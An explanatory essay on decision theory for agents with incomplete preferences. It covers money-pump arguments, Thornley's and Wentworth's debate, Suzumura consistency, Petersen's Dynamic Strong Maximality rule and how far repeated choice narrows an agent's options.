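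These obstacles may also explain why nobody has got rich by arranging such contracts in real markets, a question Wentworth and Lorell put to economists. Most economists say that real markets don't behave like a single utility maximiser. If they are right, a suitable contract could benefit all the traders, and whoever arranged it could keep a share of the gains. But designing such contracts and explaining them to traders may cost more than they would bring in. Soares accepts that many existing systems pass up sure gains, and agrees that the pancreas and the thalamus will not start making side deals over energy. His prediction is about systems whose members are clever enough to look for such deals and want the proceeds.

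A single agent with incomplete preferences has fewer reasons than a group to forgo such a contract. Its "members" may be just the utility functions that describe it, in which case there is no private information or difference in beliefs between them. The agent can adopt the balanced contract as its own policy, and by its original preferences the result is better than if it judged each trade by the veto rule.

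### Far-sighted contracts and short-sighted trades

In this story, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but once trading begins they compare each topping only with the one they have. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia. They think it can still be realistic, because a short-sighted agent's preferences may be shaped by something far-sighted, such as a human designer, evolution, or the training process that adjusts a neural network.

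The alternative is to let the members look ahead while they trade. If offers name the pizza that the pair must give up, and many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, John and David should value a mushroom pizza for what they can trade it for. But this value falls as they run out of time to find a vegetarian, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. The contract would have to be a policy that depends on the circumstances rather than a fixed ranking. The authors expect most of the argument to still hold after this change, but they don't work it out.

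Thornley replied that members who look ahead wouldn't need the contract. If the pair follow the Caprice Rule and know that they can reach pepperoni by way of anchovy, they won't keep the mushroom pizza, just as the holidaymaker won't keep A in the single-sweetening pump. They get the benefit of the contract without completing their preferences. In Thornley's view, Wentworth and Lorell had refuted only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto.

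Another commenter tried to get round this by adding an earlier choice to pay a small fee and fill the gap in the agent's preferences before trading began. The commenter withdrew the idea after realising that an agent following the Caprice Rule would never have ended up with mushroom, and so had no reason to pay.

A defender of contracts might say that real agents are often short-sighted. Thornley answered that such agents don't notice what they are missing. If the pair keep their mushroom pizza without knowing that pepperoni was coming, their experience gives them no reason to change their preferences. As Thornley understood it, the coherence argument was supposed to show that capable agents would see for themselves that they had to become utility maximisers. The pizza argument shows that a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences, though a designer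 who wanted the agent to have gaps in its preferences could decide not to.

Thornley also questioned whether completing the preferences always helps a short-sighted agent. Suppose the holidaymaker will face one of two situations, each with probability 1/2. In the first, choosing the mountains (A) means missing a chance of A+. In the second, choosing the sea (B) means missing a chance of B+. If the holidaymaker chooses A with probability p, they carry out a dominated plan with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 whatever p is, so committing them to A or to B makes no difference. If the first situation had probability 0.6, committing them to B would reduce the risk to 0.4, but only foresight could reduce it further.

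This example assumes that the holidaymaker is equally likely to choose A in both situations. But someone who follows the veto rule keeps what they have. If they held A in the first situation and B in the second, they would miss the improvement every time, and committing them to B would halve the risk. So the example is weaker against Wentworth and Lorell's own setup than it first appears. However, committing in advance also helps short-sighted agents whose preferences are complete. An agent that always prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and mushroom to anchovy, will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy even when it could get pepperoni next. It refuses because it doesn't look ahead, and filling gaps in its preferences wouldn't help because there are none.

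The designer's point of view may still be the right one for predicting AI systems. Another participant observed that a short-sighted agent with circular preferences wouldn't mind losing money either, since each trade gives it something it prefers. If we expect capable systems to lack such preferences, this is because training penalises losses that the agent wouldn't notice. The same pressure could fill gaps in an agent's preferences. It could also teach the agent to look ahead, and the participant thought it would be odd for training to eliminate dominated plans while leaving the agent short-sighted. Thornley granted that training might make gaps hard to preserve, but considered this separate from the problem that coherence arguments raise.

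Wentworth objected to the Caprice Rule because real agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make, a problem even for agents that look ahead. He suspected that small decision trees make the rule look better than it is, since they assign probability zero to almost every trade that could happen in the real world. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain sequence of trades as a lottery, and this works in principle for a tree of any size. But ten yes-or-no offers produce 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and applying a fixed ranking is much easier than comparing them all.

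The lottery answer led to a further dispute. A commenter objected that the Caprice Rule must be mistaken to let the holidaymaker keep A when swapping it for B would give them an even chance of going on to A+. Whether or not the second offer comes, swapping leads either to something better than A or to something they don't disprefer to A. Thornley replied that this way of reasoning goes round in a circle. Consider four prospects that depend on one coin toss:

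| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | B | B |
| Second | B− | A+ |
| Third | A | A |
| Fourth | A− | B+ |

The first prospect is better than the second if the coin lands heads, and the holidaymaker has a preferential gap between them if it lands tails. The commenter's principle implies that they should prefer the first. But it also implies that they should prefer the second to the third, the third to the fourth, and the fourth to the first. Someone who wants to avoid circular preferences therefore can't accept the principle, and keeping A remains permissible.

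Wentworth also observed that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent had no objection to having its preference gaps filled, and Thornley largely conceded this. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist losing that preference, because it would then choose y, which is worse by its current standards. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason, because if it came to prefer x, it would choose x, which it already regards as acceptable. Thornley called this a serious limitation and hoped to train agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences, but did not want to rely on that alone.

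## Petersen's rule for choosing among plans

Thornley and Wentworth argued mostly from small examples, which Wentworth suspected favoured Thornley. In August 2023 Sami Petersen, who works on economic theory, published results that hold for decision trees of any finite size. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that preferential gaps lead agents to carry out dominated plans, and proposes a rule that prevents this. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. It therefore can't be pumped into a loss, so every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable and hence invulnerable.

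### Consistency without transitivity

Most of Petersen's results don't assume that preferences are transitive. Transitivity can require an agent to rank two options that it can't compare. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a weaker condition in 1976. Preferences are *Suzumura consistent* if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. That is, if X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then Xₙ is not strictly preferred to X₁.

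Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, illustrates the condition with a teacher who knows her students' abilities only roughly:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. She puts Ann above Bob, because Ann is better at maths and their English ranges overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to put Ann at least as high as Carol. Suzumura consistency requires only that she not put Carol above Ann or level with her. (One could object that Bob and Carol look more like a preferential gap than a tie, since a slightly better maths score for Bob would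 hardly settle the matter.)

Suzumura consistency is a natural minimal requirement on incomplete preferences. Bradley notes that preferences have a complete and transitive extension if and only if they satisfy it, and that any complete preferences that satisfy it are transitive. The holidaymaker's preferences satisfy it because they are transitive.

The usual choice rule for agents with gaps in their preferences is *maximality*, which permits any option unless the agent strictly prefers another available option to it. If the teacher has one prize to give, maximality excludes Bob but permits Carol, although the teacher ranks Bob and Carol equally. Bradley thinks an agent should treat options alike if it is indifferent between them, and proposes *strong maximality* instead. The agent first removes every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then removes any option it regards as equal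 to a removed one, and repeats this second step until there is nothing more to remove. In the prize example, this leaves only Ann. If Ann and Carol were the only candidates, the rule would permit either.

Bradley proved that, with finitely many options, strong maximality always permits at least one of them if and only if the agent is Suzumura consistent. When preferences are transitive, strong maximality gives the same answers as maximality. The holidaymaker's preferences are transitive, so an option is strongly maximal for them exactly when they don't prefer any other available option to it.

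### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality* or DSM, applies this test to plans and adds a comparison with the past. A plan is permissible at a node if and only if:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node, and
- (b) no other plan that passes (a) was previously more choiceworthy.

Clause (a) depends only on what the agent can still do. Clause (b) creates the commitment by using earlier comparisons to decide between plans that are now equally acceptable.

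Petersen's summary tells the agent to pick a plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated earlier. Taken literally, this would let the holidaymaker pay to swap back in the single-souring pump, because only B and A− remain at the second node and B never dominated A−. A did, but it is no longer available. For Petersen's results to hold, "more choiceworthy" must instead refer to the plans' earlier status. At the first node, the plan that leads to B was acceptable and the plan that leads to A− was not, so B was more choiceworthy and clause (b) removes A−.

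The rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, because clause (b) chooses only among plans that have passed clause (a). If the agent is Suzumura consistent, the rule also always permits at least one plan. Thornley's original rule can leave an agent with no permitted option. For example, if a holidaymaker has given up A and can now get only A− or A−−, it forbids both. Under DSM, clause (a) removes A−−, which leaves A− as the only plan for clause (b) to consider, so the holidaymaker takes A−.

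We can apply Petersen's rule to the Precaution Money Pump, in which a holidaymaker who follows Gustafsson's principles pays $10 at the start. B− scores 290 and 390 on the two utility functions used earlier.

| Node | Choice | Outcomes still reachable | After clause (a) | After clause (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take A−, or go on | A−, A−−, B, A, B− | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | Take A−−, or go on | A−−, B, A, B− | A, B | A, B |
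| 3 | Take B, or go on | B, A, B− | A, B | A, B |
| 4 | A or B− | A, B− | A, B− | A |

The holidaymaker refuses to pay $10 and then $20. At node 3 they may take B or go on, but if they go on they must keep A. Either way, they pay nothing. Gustafsson's argument starts from the premise that either choice at node 4 would be rational, which is false under DSM.

At node 4 the holidaymaker has a gap between A and B−, so clause (a) permits both. Clause (b) removes B− because B was available earlier and made B− unacceptable, while A was acceptable all along. If the same holidaymaker faced a choice between A and B− with no earlier options, DSM would permit either. The two situations differ only in the options already passed up, so DSM violates Decision-Tree Separability, which is why an agent that follows it escapes Gustafsson's pump.

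### What the six propositions establish

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should connect its choices over time, so Petersen treats naive, sophisticated and resolute agents separately. Under *certainty*, the agent knows the decision tree, which contains no chance events.

| Proposition | Agent | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, using strong maximality | Certainty | Unexploitable |
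| 2 | Naive, using DSM | Certainty | A plan is permissible now if and only if it remains permissible later |
| 3 | Naive, using DSM | Chance events whose probabilities don't depend on later plans | The same |
| 4 | Sophisticated, using strong maximality with splitting | Certainty is enough to produce a failure | Not always opportunistic |
| 5 | Sophisticated, using DSM with splitting | Certainty | Reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
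| 6 | Sophisticated, using DSM | Chance events of any kind | As in Proposition 2 |

All six assume Suzumura consistency.

Proposition 1 follows almost directly from that assumption. To force a myopic agent from A to A−, a trader must at every step offer it something it strictly prefers to what it has. Since the agent also prefers A to A−, its preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. If the agent lacks a strict preference at any step, it can refuse the trade, so the pump is non-forcing.

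This doesn't refute Gustafsson. A myopic holidaymaker in the Precaution Money Pump refuses both fees, because they prefer A to A− and to A−−. Gustafsson's pump forces a payment only from agents that look ahead and accept minimal precaution. The myopic holidaymaker can still refuse B at node 3 and then accept B− at node 4, which costs them $10. Being unexploitable is therefore fairly weak protection.

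A naive agent picks a permissible plan afresh at each node. Proposition 2 shows that if it follows DSM, it can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. Petersen calls this result unsurprising. If nothing beats a plan at the start, nothing will beat it later, when fewer plans remain, and clause (b) won't remove a plan that was acceptable all along. A plan that was unacceptable at the start may pass clause (a) later, as A− does in the single-souring pump. But an agent that has followed DSM so far must have reached that node on an acceptable plan, and because that plan is still available, clause (b) removes the one that was unacceptable at the start.

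It shows that commitment need not mean keeping to one plan. A holidaymaker who sets out to keep A may switch to B at node 3. They only have to avoid plans that were unacceptable from the beginning.

Proposition 3 adds chance events. A plan must include an instruction for each possible result, and its score on each utility function is an average weighted by the probabilities. Petersen also assumes that the agent's preferences between later courses of action stay the same as it moves through the tree. Suppose the chance of rain is one in four, and a plan's instruction for rain scores 10 less than an alternative on both utility functions. Replacing that instruction raises the whole plan's score by 2.5 on both functions, so the plan was already dominated before anyone knew the weather. An acceptable plan therefore can't contain an instruction if the agent will later strictly prefer an alternative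 to it.

This argument fails if changing the instruction also changes the probability of rain. Holiday plans don't affect the weather, but an agent's plans may affect the behaviour of someone who predicts what the agent will do. This happens in *Sequential Transparent Newcomb*, a problem devised by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus. As the problem is usually told, a predictor puts a large sum in a see-through box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a smaller sum behind. Planning to leave the smaller sum makes a full box more likely, but once the agent sees a full box, it does better by taking both sums. A naive agent will therefore adopt the plan and then abandon it. Agents with complete preferences do the same, so incomplete preferences aren't the cause.

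### Why sophisticated agents need the rule

A sophisticated agent won't adopt a plan that it expects to abandon, but gaps in its preferences make its later choices hard to predict. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a *splitting* procedure for such cases, in which the agent divides the problem into versions, one for each option it might take, solves each version, and compares the solutions. In one version of the single-souring pump, the holidaymaker will take B at the second node, so they may aim for A or B. In the other, they will take A−, so they keep A. Comparing the solutions leaves A and B. Rabinowicz supposes that the holidaymaker will carry out whichever they choose as long as they have no "positive reason for deviation", so splitting already involves some commitment.

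According to Proposition 4, this isn't enough if the agent uses only strong maximality. The problem can arise when preferences aren't transitive. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. It can take Z now, or move on to a choice between X and Y. Working backward, it sees that it would choose X over Y, so it compares Z only with X. Since it has no preference between those two, it may take Z, even though Y was available and it prefers Y to Z.

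The failure occurs because backward induction compares only a few options at a time, and the agent eliminated Y before using it to eliminate Z. X and Z are both acceptable when they are the only options, but adding Y makes Z unacceptable while X remains acceptable. A rule with this result violates what choice theorists call *Set Expansion*, which requires that if two options are both acceptable in a small set and one remains acceptable in a larger set containing it, the other does too.

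Under Proposition 5, an agent that uses DSM doesn't make this mistake. Clause (a) covers every plan available at the first node, including the plan to take Y, so it removes Z. The agent moves on and takes X. This probably isn't much of a gain, since the agent doesn't prefer X to Z and would never have taken Y. A defender of Petersen's rule has to say that an agent should reject an option because of another option that it would also reject.

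This puzzle doesn't arise when strict preference is transitive. An agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z then also prefers X to Z, so it will reject Z whether or not it has already dropped Y. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) shows that backward induction over whole plans works with maximality for agents whose probabilities are imprecise, and the strict preferences of these agents are transitive.

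Petersen's own work also seems to have moved toward assuming transitivity. In *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, a talk at Oxford, Petersen (2024) still presented a rule that doesn't require it. According to PhilPeople, a database of philosophers' work, the later paper *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom* concerns preferences that are incomplete but transitive. Little is lost by assuming transitivity, at least for agents that prefer one gamble to another when all their utility functions rank it higher. Each function's ranking is transitive, so the preferences based on their agreement are too.

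Proposition 6 covers chance events whose probabilities depend on what the agent plans to do. Backward induction handles them by considering only plans that the agent would carry out. In the Newcomb problem, the agent foresees that it would take both sums, so it never adopts the plan to leave one behind. Its plans are consistent over time, in the sense that it does as well as possible with the plans it can be expected to follow, but a good predictor will leave the large box empty. A resolute agent could do better by planning to leave the smaller sum and keeping to that plan. Petersen gives no formal proof for resolute agents, since an agent that adopts an acceptable plan and never departs from it can't end up with an unacceptable one.

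### The cost of looking back

An agent that follows DSM has to remember which plans were acceptable earlier, because otherwise clause (b) can't remove anything. Under certainty, it could instead remember just the plan it adopted, as long as it then kept to that plan.

Looking back also makes decision problems harder to solve in pieces. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) studies the requirement that the solution to a decision tree shouldn't depend on any larger tree that contains it, a close relative of Separability. According to the paper, this property is useful in practice because it allows efficient methods such as backward induction. An agent with the property can solve the choice between A and B− once and reuse the answer wherever the choice comes up. Under DSM, the answer depends on whether B was available earlier, which could require a lot of computation for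 an AI system that faces the same small choices in many contexts.

To follow the rule, the agent also needs foresight, although it doesn't have to be right about the future. Petersen's results concern the tree that the agent believes it faces. If it wrongly assigns probability zero to an offer, it may miss something better, but so may an agent with complete preferences. Petersen made this point in reply to a commenter who raised Wentworth's worry about small trees, and added that the results assume nothing about a tree's size or complexity. They do assume that the agent can compare the plans in the tree, which is hard when the tree is large. Options that the agent had never considered need a separate treatment.

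Petersen shows that DSM is *sufficient* for invulnerability, which is enough to refute the claim that an agent with gaps must carry out dominated plans. This doesn't show that rationality requires agents to follow DSM, and Gustafsson can still say that someone who takes B− at node 4 makes no mistake at that node. The later paper offers a possible reply, because it characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for an agent with incomplete preferences that wants to be consistent over time. If every looser rule would allow inconsistency, no less demanding rule would meet that agent's aim.

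Whether consistency justifies this restriction depends on the case. If Abraham foresaw the choice at the foot of the mountain when he set out, and still has a preferential gap when he gets there, DSM requires him to kill his son. He may turn back only if he comes to prefer it. People who find the rule sensible for holidays may therefore reject it as a general requirement of rationality, but still accept that some agent could behave this way.

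### Gambles over options the agent can't rank

Once chance enters the tree, plans become gambles, and the holidaymaker has to compare gambles whose outcomes they can't rank. Petersen's agent prefers one gamble to another if it has a higher expected score on every utility function. Philosophers disagree about whether this is right. The standard test is called *Opaque Sweetening*:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Function favouring mountains | Function favouring sea |
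|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B | 350 | 350 |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ | 360 | 360 |

The sweetened gamble gives the same chances of mountains and sea as the plain gamble, with $10 more either way. But however the coin lands, the holidaymaker won't prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the plain gamble's. On heads they compare B+ with A, and on tails A+ with B, and they have a gap between the two outcomes each time.

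According to a principle called *Statewise Maximality*, agents therefore needn't prefer the sweetened gamble. Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend a similar principle in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue against it in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, assuming for the sake of argument that gaps are rational, which they doubt. They defend *Stochastic Dominance*, which requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers.

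One argument for Statewise Maximality is that the holidaymaker may defer to their better-informed future self, who will know how the coin landed and will have no preference. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference isn't generally reliable. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The holidaymaker should be indifferent between the gambles now, even though they know their future self won't be indifferent between the results.

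Another argument is that a preference between gambles should help people get outcomes they prefer, and the sweetened gamble can't do that. Francis and Gustafsson answer that preferences between gambles should depend on the considerations that favour each outcome, even when these don't settle which outcome the agent prefers overall. Any consideration that favours the mountains over the sea supports both gambles equally, since each gives an even chance of either, and the money favours the sweetened one. They extend this to a choice of jobs. One job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The other is an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and time off in proportion to their amounts should prefer the first job, even if they wouldn't prefer it to either package in the gamble.

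Their direct argument for the sweetened gamble uses three assumptions. Preferences are transitive. States in which two gambles give the same outcome can be ignored when comparing them (the *Sure-Thing Principle*). And if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, the agent doesn't care which side of a fair coin brings which. Let D be a week in bed with flu, which is worse than A and B in every respect, and consider three equally likely states:

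| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | D |
| G₂ | D | B | A |
| G₃ | B | D | A |
| G₄ | B | A | D |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in swapping D with A or B between two states, so the holidaymaker is indifferent between neighbours and, by transitivity, between G₁ and G₄. These two give the same outcome in state 3, so the holidaymaker doesn't care whether state 1 brings A and state 2 brings B, or the reverse. The holidaymaker is therefore indifferent between the plain gamble and one that gives B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble adds $10 to that one on each side of the coin, so it is better than that one and, by transitivity, better than the plain gamble.

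A critic might say that the assumption about coins comes close to assuming the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the assumption applies only to outcomes the agent can fully compare, where ordinary reasoning about chances isn't in dispute. That seems fair, although anyone who thinks gaps in preferences make gambles a special case could still reject the Sure-Thing Principle.

Petersen's rule fits their verdict here, since both functions give the sweetened gamble 10 more. But their principle, as worded, goes further than his rule. It favours a gamble if, for each possible outcome, the gamble is at least as likely to bring something at least as preferred, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Suppose the holidaymaker can choose between two coin tosses. The safe one gives A or B. The risky one gives either the mountains with $210, which they prefer to both A and B, or no holiday,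 which scores 0 on both functions. Each gamble gives a one-in-two chance of something at least as preferred as A, and the same chance of something at least as preferred as B. Only the risky gamble offers any chance of the mountains with $210, so the principle requires the holidaymaker to prefer it. Petersen's agent would refuse it, because it scores 255 and 205 on the two functions, while the safe gamble scores 350 on both. A more careful version of the principle would also count the chance of getting something that is at least as preferred as A or at least as preferred as B, which is certain with the safe gamble and one in two with the risky one. Petersen's rule is compatible with that version.

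Comparing gambles in the same way shows that an agent under uncertainty may need to remember more than the options it has passed up. Suppose the trader tosses a coin, then offers A or B− on heads and B or A− on tails.

| Plan | Function favouring mountains | Function favouring sea |
|---|---|---|
| A on heads, B on tails | 350 | 350 |
| A on heads, A− on tails | 395 | 295 |
| B− on heads, B on tails | 295 | 395 |
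| B− on heads, A− on tails | 340 | 340 |

Clause (a) excludes the plan that scores 340, because the plan to take A on heads and B on tails scores higher on both functions. But one acceptable plan includes taking B− on heads, and another includes taking A− on tails. A naive holidaymaker who chooses again after the toss could be disposed to do both. That would give them an even chance of mountains or sea, which they could have had with $10 more. Proposition 3 protects them only if it applies to whole plans, so that after the coin lands heads they still consider what they would have done on tails.

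## How far repeated choice narrows an agent's options

Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), the options an agent has given up restrict what it may do now. In the single-souring pump, for example, a holidaymaker who gave up A for B may not then take A−. An agent that makes thousands of choices will give up thousands of options, and each could rule out a few later choices. The agent might eventually have so little freedom left that the gaps in its preferences no longer affect what it does.

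*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes a concern about *trammelling*, the narrowing, through repeated choice, of what an agent with incomplete preferences may choose. At the extreme, the agent would act exactly like one that has complete preferences and always picks a best option. Designers who wanted an AI system with preferential gaps would then gain nothing by protecting the gaps from money pumps.

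Petersen sorts the cases by what the agent knows about its decision tree, whether the tree contains chance events, and whether the agent may come across outcomes it had not thought of.

| What the agent knows | Choices only | Choices and chance events |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the tree | No trammelling (conceptual argument) | No trammelling (conceptual argument) |
| It has a probability for every tree it might face | As for a known tree with chance events | As for a known tree with chance events |
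| It hasn't considered some branches, but they contain no new outcomes | No trammelling (proof) | Left open |
| It hasn't considered some branches, and they contain new outcomes | Some trammelling, within a bound (proof) | Left open |

The second row needs no separate argument, because we can represent an agent's uncertainty about which of two trees it faces as a single larger tree that starts with a chance event and continues with one tree or the other.

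### When the agent has considered the whole tree

Petersen and Eric Chen, who together wrote the part of the article about known trees, start from Bradley's distinction between what an agent's preferences permit it to choose, what they require it to choose, and what it actually chooses. A holidaymaker with a gap between A and B may choose either, and isn't required to choose A even if they do. On Petersen and Chen's view, trammelling concerns only what the agent may choose. Someone who always goes to the mountains out of habit isn't trammelled, as long as the sea would have been equally acceptable. The same is true of the "coherently arbitrary" people in *Choices without preferences*.

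Suppose the holidaymaker picks A over B and knows that the trader will later offer the same choice again. DSM does not require them to pick A the second time, because it restricts only the final outcome. Every plan for the two choices ends in either A or B, both of which are acceptable, so every plan is acceptable.

The single-souring pump looks more worrying, because an observer could predict the holidaymaker's second choice from a complete ranking that puts B above A. Petersen and Chen reply that A− was never acceptable, because the holidaymaker could have had A. At the start, the holidaymaker had two acceptable outcomes, A and B, and getting B meant giving up A.

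An agent with incomplete preferences is like a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can tell where it will end up. But this doesn't mean that it has come to prefer hay to water, and on another day it might walk to the water.

The agent may also reach the end of its decision tree and then face another one. If it had thought this was possible, the new tree was already part of the old one, as the continuation of a chance event. The agent's plan therefore covered it, and by Petersen's third proposition that plan was acceptable at the start.

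Petersen describes this as a conceptual argument rather than a formal result. The underlying mathematics isn't in doubt, but it can't show whether an agent counts as free because it *could* have adopted a different plan.

The question becomes harder if the agent gets something at every step rather than only at the end. Suppose the holidaymaker chooses between A and B this year and between A and B− next year, and their scores for the two years add up.

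| This year | Next year | Function favouring mountains | Function favouring sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 800 | 600 |
| A | B− | 690 | 690 |
| B | A | 700 | 700 |
| B | B− | 590 | 790 |

Going to the mountains (A) this year and paying $10 extra to go to the sea (B−) next year is a dominated plan, because the holidaymaker could go to the sea this year without the extra charge and to the mountains next year. So if they choose A this year, they must choose A again next year, even though they could choose B− if next year's choice were the only one.

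More years bring more restrictions of this kind. If the agent can also toss coins to decide between plans, a plan is undominated only if, in every year, it picks an option that scores highest on the same weighted average of the two functions. The complete class theorem rests on the same geometrical reason. After a long and varied series of choices, an observer would find that the holidaymaker gives up money for sea or mountains at a nearly constant rate, as one would expect from someone with complete preferences. Petersen and Chen can still say that the holidaymaker was free to adopt any weights at the start, so the set of acceptable plans never shrank. Wentworth later objected that safety depends on what an agent actually does, not on what it might have planned.

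### Branches the agent hasn't considered

The conceptual argument works only if the agent's original plan covered whatever happens, so it can't apply to *awareness growth*, where the agent discovers that its tree contains choices or outcomes it had not considered. For example, the holidaymaker swaps A for B, thinking the matter is closed, but the trader then comes back and offers A− for B.

If the holidaymaker had thought that he might come back, they would have compared A, B and A− at the outset and found that A beats A−. Instead, they chose first between A and B and then between B and A−, so they never had a chance to rule out A− by comparing it with A. Both options were acceptable each time. If they must now take B to avoid ending up with something worse than they gave up, their earlier choice has taken away an option.

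Petersen's first result covers surprises that introduce no new outcomes. According to Proposition 7, if a tree contains no chance events, an agent that follows DSM can still choose any outcome that was acceptable at the start and is still available. Suppose the holidaymaker chose B from a list of A, A− and B, and then learns that they may exchange it for anything else on the list. Under DSM, they may keep B or take A. The proof relies on *Set Contraction*, the property that an option acceptable in a large set stays acceptable in any smaller set that contains it, because removing options cannot introduce one that beats it.

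New outcomes make this reasoning fail, because something can turn up that wasn't on the original list. The surprise offer of A− is the simplest case, and for such cases Petersen extends the rule. After a surprise, the agent joins the new tree to the old one at the point it has reached. Under *Global-DSM*, a plan is permissible if and only if:

- (i) it is permissible in the new tree, and
- (ii) no other plan that passes (i) was more choiceworthy from the start of the combined tree.

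Both B and A− satisfy the first clause. The combined tree also includes A, which the holidaymaker prefers to A− but not to B, so the second clause rules out A−. The holidaymaker must therefore keep B, despite having a preferential gap between B and A−. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling.

Under the rule, the agent ignores surprises on branches it can no longer reach, such as the news that anyone who took B could have exchanged it for A+. An agent with complete preferences can miss out in the same way.

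Completeness does seem to help against one sort of surprise. Suppose an agent prefers A to C and C to B, but has a preferential gap between A and B. It takes B over A, then discovers that it can swap B for C. Keeping B is worse than taking C, but C is worse than the A it gave up. An agent with complete and consistent preferences would have preferred A to B, and so would not have taken B. Petersen therefore assumes from this point on that preferences are transitive, which excludes the case.

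With transitive preferences, an agent that can keep what it has will always find something acceptable. Suppose it chose B because no option it knew of was better. If no new option beats B either, it can keep B. If some do, it can choose one of them, N, that no other new option beats. Nothing the agent gave up can beat N, because by transitivity it would also beat B. The first published version of the article included a similar result, Proposition 8, that agents with transitive preferences avoid needless losses under awareness growth. The current version omits it and renumbers the original Propositions 9 and 10.

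### What stays open

Proposition 9 gives a condition under which surprises can't narrow an agent's options. If preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, an agent that follows Global-DSM may choose any of the available outcomes as long as it has preferential gaps between all of them and prefers no other outcome, available or not, to any of them. This is because the rule's second clause removes an outcome only if a better one was available earlier, and here no outcome is better.

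To work out how many outcomes meet this condition, Petersen divides them into *comparability classes*. Two outcomes are in the same class exactly when the agent can compare them. According to Proposition 10, the agent always remains free to choose between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. A corollary is that if the best outcomes of several classes are available together, the agent may choose any of them.

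Suppose there are only twelve holidays: a week in the mountains, at sea or in a city, each in four grades. Grades 1 to 4 come with $100, $90, $80 and $70 respectively. The holidaymaker prefers more money when the destination is the same, and has a preferential gap between any two holidays with different destinations. They begin with a choice between two holidays and don't foresee any later offers.

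| Round | On offer | Ruled out | Permissible | Taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mountains 2, sea 3 | None | Mountains 2, sea 3 | Sea 3 |
| 2 | Sea 3, mountains 3, city 4 | Mountains 3, by mountains 2 | Sea 3, city 4 | City 4 |
| 3 | City 4, sea 4, mountains 1 | Sea 4, by sea 3 | City 4, mountains 1 | City 4 |
| 4 | City 4, mountains 2, sea 2 | Mountains 2, by mountains 1 | City 4, sea 2 | Sea 2 |
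| 5 | Sea 2, mountains 1, sea 1, city 1 | Sea 2, by sea 1 | Mountains 1, sea 1, city 1 | Any of the three |

Mountains 2 is acceptable in round 1 but not in round 4, because the holidaymaker turned down mountains 1 in round 3. They may still take mountains 1 itself in round 5. No sequence of offers could make mountains 1 unacceptable, since none of the twelve holidays is better. Each of the nine holidays that aren't the best in their class becomes unacceptable once the holidaymaker gives up a better one in the same class, as long as something from another class remains acceptable.

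The article describes trammelling as "bounded above by the number of comparability classes", meaning that at least as many outcomes stay open as there are classes, here three out of twelve. This may be enough for a designer, since an agent has little reason to want the third-best holiday in the mountains when it can have the best.

But an agent's freedom to choose among the three best holidays doesn't prove that it still has preferential gaps between them, since an indifferent agent would have the same freedom. The sweetening test can't distinguish gaps from indifference here, because no better option exists.

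The gaps can still show up when none of the three best holidays is on offer. Suppose the holidaymaker chooses city 1 over mountains 1 and sea 1, and the trader then unexpectedly cancels it and offers only mountains 2 and sea 3. Both are worse than something the holidaymaker has given up, so the second clause doesn't favour either, and both are acceptable. Both options would also be acceptable if the trader offered mountains 3 and sea 3. No complete ranking fits these permissions, because it would have to put sea 3 level with both mountains 2 and mountains 3, although the holidaymaker prefers mountains 2 to mountains 3. Repeated choice can therefore narrow an agent's options a good deal without completing its preferences, but it takes an unlucky turn of events to reveal this.

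### When the classes don't exist

The division into classes works only if comparability is transitive, meaning that an agent that can compare X with Y, and Y with Z, can also compare X with Z. The pizza preferences in *Why Not Subagents?* don't satisfy this condition. John and David prefer sausage to both mushroom and anchovy, but they can't compare mushroom with anchovy. Sausage would have to share a class with each of the other two, which would put mushroom and anchovy in the same class even though they can't be compared. Proposition 10 therefore doesn't apply to John and David.

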